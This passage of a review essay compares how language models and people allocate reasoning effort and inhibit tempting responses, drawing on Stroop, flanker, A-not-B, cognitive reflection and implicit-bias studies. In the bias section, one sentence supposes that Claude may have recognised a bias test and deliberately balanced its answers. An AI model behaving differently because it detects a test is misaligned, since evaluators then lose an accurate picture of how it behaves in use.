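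The pattern also appears outside puzzles with one right answer. In *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, Davidson (2025) found that for all three models he tested, the length of the reasoning trace predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions. People and models both took longer when important variables were held constant, presumably because the cases were harder to tell apart.

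Hu and Wang review several objections to this finding. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that models write at length even about 2 + 2, and that changing the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B had a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They suspect that trace length reflects a learned habit of writing. Others argued that traces may not represent the computation behind them, or that two systems can behave alike for different reasons, just as birds and cars move by different means. De Varda and colleagues replied that they claimed a similarity in how effort matches a problem's demands, not in the algorithm.

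Hu and Wang's own experiment is some evidence against the objection that length is only habit. They tested two GPT-OSS models on pairs of arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as whether the sum required carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the version that should be harder. These are closer to 16 independent results, because the same problems appeared at three effort settings that hardly changed the length of the arithmetic traces. More tellingly, carrying reliably slowed people down when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model showed a similar contrast.

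Their main conclusion, that the match with people does not depend on reasoning effort, is less well supported. They say in advance that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the effort setting did not change the length of the traces, and then report that it changed the length only modestly. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

### Why similar cost does not show a similar process

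Almost any method takes longer on a harder problem, whether or not it searches. Consider a tree with two branches at every choice. An exhaustive search visits every position, including the start, for a total of 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 positions in trees of depth 1 to 5. A solver that doesn't search, and just takes the first branch it sees at every choice, needs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 steps. On the logarithmic scale that Hu and Wang used, the correlation between these two sets of counts is 0.98.

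A correlation across problems also doesn't show what the extra effort does. On a hard problem, a person might spend the time considering new options while a model repeats a calculation it has already done. To compare the processes, researchers would need to look at how people and models use extra time on the same problem, and whether it changes their answers.

### Written trees and inferred trees

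Researchers obtain search trees differently for people and for language models, so comparing the trees is less direct than it seems. Chen and colleagues read the language models' trees directly from the traces and found average maximum depths of 1.00 to 3.48 plies. The 4 to 6 plies for people come from a model fitted to their moves, because human trees can't be observed. The human figure therefore includes unspoken steps, while the language-model figure leaves out anything the models computed without writing it down. The players' own remarks about their planning suggest that a person's spoken account of a game might also yield a shallow tree.

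The evidence about how moves are chosen also differs between people and language models. For people, the fitted model builds its own tree and selects which replies to examine as it goes. For language models, the choice rule uses the lopsided trees in their traces. A tree search could fit people better than language models partly because the trees it builds for people are more complete.

To compare people and language models more fairly, researchers could record people thinking aloud during four-in-a-row and extract trees from the transcripts with the method used for reasoning traces. They could also fit van Opheusden and colleagues' search model to the language models' moves alone. If the depth inferred from the moves turned out much greater than the depth written in the traces, the traces would be leaving out part of the search. If the language models' inferred and written depths were both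 shallow, while practised players remained deep on both measures, the difference in planning would be much better established.

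## Inhibiting an impulsive response, in people and in models

A person can avoid a bad choice without comparing many options by not acting on the first one that comes to mind. Psychologists call a response that comes first through habit or salience "prepotent", and they use "inhibition" to mean holding it back so that another response is possible. Someone who starts driving to the office on a Saturday and then stops has inhibited a habit, even if they haven't considered other routes.

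### How psychologists measure inhibition

In a stop-signal task, a person presses a button as soon as an arrow appears. On some trials a tone follows shortly after the arrow, and the person must then try not to press. Gordon Logan and William Cowan (1984) described this as a race between two independent processes, one leading to the press and one cancelling it. The person fails to stop when

go time < delay before the tone + stopping time.

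Suppose a person's go times are equally likely to be 400, 450, 500, 550 or 600 milliseconds. The tone comes after 250 milliseconds, and stopping takes 220. Stopping therefore finishes at 470 milliseconds, too late for the two fastest go times, so the person presses on 40% of the trials with a tone. Researchers can't observe the stopping time, so they estimate it from how often the person fails to stop. A 40% failure rate means that stopping finished between 450 and 500 milliseconds, and subtracting the 250-millisecond delay puts the stopping time between 200 and 250.

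Other tasks pit a habit or a distraction against an instruction:

- Stroop: people see a colour word and name the colour of the ink. The word "red" in blue ink is incongruent, and people tend to be slower and less accurate on it than on a congruent item, such as "red" in red ink.
- Flanker: people respond to the symbol in the middle of a row and ignore its neighbours, which may call for a different response.
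- Go/no-go: people press for one signal and withhold the press for another.

The best-known puzzle of this kind comes from Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

Bago and De Neys (2019) had people answer the bat-and-ball problem twice, first quickly while remembering something else and then with time to reflect. Those who ended up with the right answer had often given it the first time, though psychologists had long assumed that such people first think of 10 cents and then reject it. So even in people, a correct answer to a question with a tempting wrong answer doesn't prove that they inhibited an impulsive response.

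### Tomasello's account of choosing

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), links inhibition closely to weighing options. He argues that early vertebrates, for which lizards are the living model, could only decide whether to carry out a particular action, while early mammals could choose between actions by imagining each one and its likely outcome. emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, a blog post on the book, recounts his example of a squirrel that sees a nut on a lower branch and looks from the nut to the trunk and back. Tomasello interprets this as comparing a jump with a run down the trunk before doing either. Spinuzzi (2023), in *Reading :: The Evolution of Agency*, quotes his view that this kind of agency depends on motivations the animal can override.

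Tomasello's later article, *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024), applies the account to children. If an adult hides a toy under cloth A several times and then, in plain sight, under cloth B, infants of about eight months often still search under A, a mistake called the A-not-B error. By about eleven months, they search under B. Tomasello argues that younger infants see an opportunity to act and take it, without comparing the two cloths. In his view, choosing includes suppressing the rejected option before acting, so he expects the abilities to choose and to suppress to develop together.

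Inhibiting an impulsive response may not be evidence that a child or animal compared options. A child who searches under B may just have a stronger memory of the last hiding place, without imagining both searches. An observer can see where a squirrel glances but has to infer what it is considering. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that AI research could learn from this evolutionary sequence. For language models, though, it is safer to test separately whether they inhibit a response and whether they compare options.

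### What would count as inhibition in a model

Long reasoning before an answer does not by itself show that a model is resisting an impulse, because its training and output format put the reasoning first whether or not there is an impulse to resist. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* tested the model on sentences that people find confusing and on ordinary control sentences. The model wrote more about the confusing ones, but even its traces for the controls were most often around 1,000 tokens long, with a second cluster near 3,000.

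A more exact definition comes from a simulation by Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*. Their agent has two networks. One learns a simple habitual policy, π₀, which gives a probability for each action. The other learns a more flexible policy, π, which can overwrite the habit. Training maximises

expected reward − λ [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)],

where L(π₀) is the complexity of the habit, L(π | π₀) is the KL divergence of the final policy from the habit, and λ sets how much both matter. The agent therefore departs from its habit only where the reward justifies it. After training on the Stroop task, the habit network attended only to the word and ignored the ink and the instruction. The divergence was greatest when the agent had to name the colour of an incongruent word.

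Suppose the word "red" is printed in blue ink. The habit gives "red" a probability of 90% and "blue" 10%, while the final policy gives "red" 5% and "blue" 95%. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90), or about 2.0. If the ink is red and the final policy gives "red" 95%, the divergence is only about 0.02, because the habit already favors the right answer.

A researcher can compare a language model's answers with reasoning switched off and on, even though the model has no separate habit network. The comparison is most useful on problems with a tempting wrong answer, provided the researcher also tests plain problems that need as much calculation but have no such answer. The figures below are invented and assume 100 problems in each set.

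| Problems and answers | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting problems, right answer | 40 | 80 |
| Tempting problems, tempting wrong answer | 50 | 12 |
| Tempting problems, other wrong answer | 10 | 8 |
| Plain problems, right answer | 70 | 85 |

Reasoning added 40 right answers on the tempting problems, but extra computation could account for most of them. On the plain problems, which had no tempting wrong answer, reasoning halved the errors from 30 to 15. Halving the 60 errors on the tempting problems would leave 30, but the model made only 20. So about 10 of the 40 extra right answers need further explanation.

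Even those 10 would not establish inhibition. A model that writes x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10 for the bat and ball gets 5 cents by algebra, and may never have given 10 cents any weight in that run. Or it may favour 10 cents at first and drop it only because the algebra supports another answer. Forcing the model to answer at many points in the trace could help separate these cases. As with "fish" in the starfish question, an answer that the model holds back should lose support before another gains it. Probes can sometimes read an early leaning towards an action, but a leaning that later disappears could likewise have been either held back or displaced by another option.

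*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) proposes another way to tell the explanations apart, using the words "some" and "or". People usually take "some of the guests left" to mean that not all of them did. If reasoning cancels this default reading, models that reason should adopt it less often, regardless of what the speaker knows. If reasoning only makes models more capable, how often they adopt the reading should depend more on whether the speaker's knowledge supports it.

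Net gains can also hide losses, because reasoning may replace right answers as well as wrong ones. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) counts both kinds of change on 77 questions from a law school admission test. GPT-5 got 72 right with thinking off and 76 with it on, gaining four answers and losing none. Four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight, but a larger set of 1,037 questions confirmed the improvement. The study doesn't show whether the four original wrong answers were tempting, so it's unclear whether thinking helped by inhibiting an impulsive response.

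The impulsive response may also differ between people and models. The bat-and-ball problem is presumably in the training data of many language models, so their first answer could be "5 cents". If the bat costs ten times as much as the ball instead of $1 more, the right answer becomes 10 cents, and a model that repeats the famous solution gets it wrong. Researchers therefore have to test which answer a model gives without reasoning, rather than assume it is the one that tempts people.

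### Stroop and go/no-go in text

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published data on people. In its Stroop task, a written label replaces the ink colour, and the model has to give the label and ignore the colour word.

| | Congruent accuracy | Incongruent accuracy | Incongruent trials answered with the word |
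|---|---|---|---|
| Models | .926 | .555 | .376 |
| People | .976 | .925 | .042 |

About 84% of the models' errors on incongruent trials (.376 out of .445) came from answering with the word, so the models were mostly not guessing at random. This looks like a failure to resist a distraction. 51 of the 54 models answered directly, without written reasoning, and the three exceptions were small (Qwen3 4B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1). The averages therefore provide almost no evidence on whether deliberation helps a model resist the word.

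Larger models did better. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra errors on incongruent trials exceeded those of people by only .043 on average, a difference that chance could explain. Only three of the nine showed more interference than people. In the go/no-go task, none of the nine made a false alarm, while people pressed on .214 of the no-go trials. All nine answered with reasoning off, so written reasoning can't explain either result.

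The text versions leave out much of what makes these tasks hard for people. In go/no-go, people have to respond quickly and may have started to press before they recognise the signal. A model gets the whole item before it answers, has no deadline and has no movement to cancel. The Stroop version has no ink and doesn't record reaction times, where much of the human effect appears. Nobody gave the text versions to people, so part of the difference between people and models may come from the format. The false-alarm figure also needs a hit rate, because a model that never pressed would make no false alarms.

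Results from another of the tasks, 2-back, hint slightly that reasoning helps. The task is to judge whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a recent letter at the wrong distance. On average, the models' rate of saying "match" was only .048 higher for true matches than for lures, compared with a difference of .367 for people. Only the three reasoning models distinguished true matches from lures better than people did. They may have resisted the lures, or they may have used their written reasoning to count back two places, which is ordinary extra computation.

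### Flankers, hidden toys and trick questions

An earlier flanker experiment seemed to show weak inhibition in all the models it tested. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) told six open models to answer "A" if the middle letter of a string was X or C, and "L" if it was B or V. Some strings were congruent, such as "XXCXX", where every letter calls for "A". Others were incongruent, such as "BBCBB", where the middle letter calls for "A" but its neighbours call for "L". The models were almost perfect on congruent strings but only about 40–60% accurate on incongruent ones, compared with 93–96% for people.

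The models don't seem to have followed the flanking letters every time, since that would have given a score close to 0% on incongruent strings. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%. De Langis and colleagues note that the models may have had trouble finding the centre of a string. Congruent strings don't test for this, since any letter gives the right answer. Even when the models were right, they gave the correct answer a lower probability on incongruent strings, which is some sign of competition between responses. The researchers deliberately left out reasoning models and chains of thought because the human tasks demand speed and so prevent people from thinking things through.

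*CogBattery* supports the suspicion that some of these models had not mastered the task. Flanker interference was not reliably greater across all 54 models than in people, but it was much greater among the 18 models that did better than chance on congruent items. The other models reduced the overall difference because a model that can't do the basic task has little accuracy to lose.

The A-not-B error also has a text version. In *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) gave four open models between 3 and 25 example questions whose correct option was always A, then a question whose answer was B. In the most extreme case, Llama3-8b's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 36% with ordinary examples to 6% with 25 examples answered A. The paper reports this 30-percentage-point drop as 83.3%, which is the relative decrease.

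The results varied. With 25 examples, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% in the small models and 8.7% in the large ones, again in relative terms. Llama3-70b's accuracy on science questions did not fall. Qwen1.5-7b improved on mathematics at every number of examples, rising from 64% to 88% with three, possibly because the last answer in the A-not-B condition was always B, which would favour a model that already tended to choose B. Llama3-8b's starting score of 36% was also below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so it is doubtful that it had learned many of the answers it failed to give.

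A model has more reason to repeat A than an infant has to search under the wrong cloth. The infant saw the toy move, while the model saw only examples in which A was right, and few-shot prompting relies on models using examples to predict answers. Han and colleagues found that having models explain their answers reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. This suggests that written reasoning can weaken the tendency to repeat A, though explaining also gives a model more computation.

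Larger and later models avoided some intuitive errors without writing out their reasoning. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested models on cognitive reflection questions and semantic illusions, which slip a false assumption into a question. GPT-3 often gave the intuitive wrong answer, as people do. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided it, and *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) describes their behaviour as "hyperrational". The version published in *Nature Computational Science* adds that the newer models stayed accurate even when the researchers prevented them from writing out their reasoning. Apparently their first response was now the right one, so they had no wrong response to inhibit.

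*BrainBench* (2026), which used more recent trick questions, found that extended thinking helped when the right answer depended on social context, because the model could reconsider an overly literal reading. It hurt on some questions about physics and the scope of words, where the model's first intuition was sometimes correct and further reasoning led it to a wrong answer.

### Automatic associations with reasoning on and off

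A cleaner test comes from social stereotypes, because some developers train models not to express them. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a word-association test that Bai and colleagues had adapted from a psychological test of automatic associations. A model gets a shuffled list of words about careers and families, and attaches a man's or a woman's name to each. The score is

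(share of career words given the man's name) + (share of family words given the woman's name) − 1.

If a model gives the man's name to five of seven career words and the woman's name to four of seven family words, it scores 5/7 + 4/7 − 1, or about 0.29. A fully stereotyped response scores 1 and an even split scores 0. The researchers ran 15 such tests, covering race, gender, religion and health, 50 times in each condition.

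| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason | 0.462 | 0.461 |

OpenAI's models also differed, at 0.413 for GPT-4.1 and 0.130 for o3, but because these are two separate models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Claude's result is one of the better candidates for inhibition. The model gave the stereotyped pairing when it answered at once and largely avoided it after reasoning. The task requires hardly any calculation, so extra computation is a less likely explanation for the change. Apsel and Jones then repeated the experiment with words such as "cause", which is neutral but often appears alongside bad outcomes. Reasoning did not reduce these non-social associations, so it doesn't seem to suppress automatic associations in general. It may suppress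 them only where the model has learned that a response is objectionable. Claude might also have recognised the list as a test of bias and balanced its answers on purpose. That would still override the first response, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

Other biases persist when models reason. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much a plausible-looking methodology increases models' trust in a source, with reasoning on and off, in three Claude models and Qwen3 32B. In one comparison, this effect was slightly larger with reasoning for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.50 with, 0.48 without) and clearly larger for Qwen (0.24 and 0.11). It was smaller only for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.33 and 0.35). The study concludes that the weakness is present before reasoning begins and that reasoning doesn't correct it.

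### When the first response is right

Holding back a correct first response can only do harm. Psychologists have found several tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six of these tasks for language models and compared direct answers with answers given after chain-of-thought reasoning.

One task used artificial grammars, which are hidden rules for arranging letters. The model received 15 strings that followed a grammar and had to classify a new string as valid or invalid. Invalid strings differed from valid ones by a single letter. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

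| Model | Direct answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

The paper's headline drop of 36.3 points compares o1-preview with GPT-4o on a subset of the problems. Like GPT-4.1 and o3, these are different models, so GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points is better evidence that reasoning caused the decline. A likely explanation is that a model can pick up many small regularities at once while processing the examples, but when it writes a chain of thought, it states a few simple rules and follows them. Tree of Thoughts narrowed the gap somewhat, but most of it remained.

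Chains of thought also reduced accuracy in all six models that Liu and colleagues tested on recognising faces, where words are a poor substitute for the image. When labels followed a simple rule with exceptions, models needed up to 331% more rounds of practice to learn them with reasoning than without. The other three tasks gave mixed results. Reasoning often helped models spot logical contradictions, probably because they can draw on more formal logic than the people in the original study could. It also helped them combine many features into one decision, which strains human memory but is easier for models because all the features are in the text.

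Evidence from newer models is more mixed. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini learned artificial grammars over several rounds. Both improved, and their scores on a questionnaire about the rules did not differ reliably. This doesn't contradict the earlier drop, because the study again compares different models and lets them learn from practice. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) switched thinking on and off in Qwen3 models and found limited evidence that thinking significantly reduced accuracy for most types of answer.

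*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on operations on individual characters, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and lower with thinking, while Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way. The paper suggests that reasoning makes the format of answers vary. If so, Qwen may have lost some points for badly formatted answers that it had worked out correctly.

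Longer reasoning is also associated with failure on tasks about what other people know or believe, according to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026). Difficult questions could cause both, but limiting the number of thinking tokens improved the results, which suggests that some of the extra reasoning was harmful. Models often started from the answer options and looked for a way to justify one of them. Instructing them to reason first and then match their conclusion to the options reduced this shortcut. Without that instruction, they did not reliably hold off from using the options.
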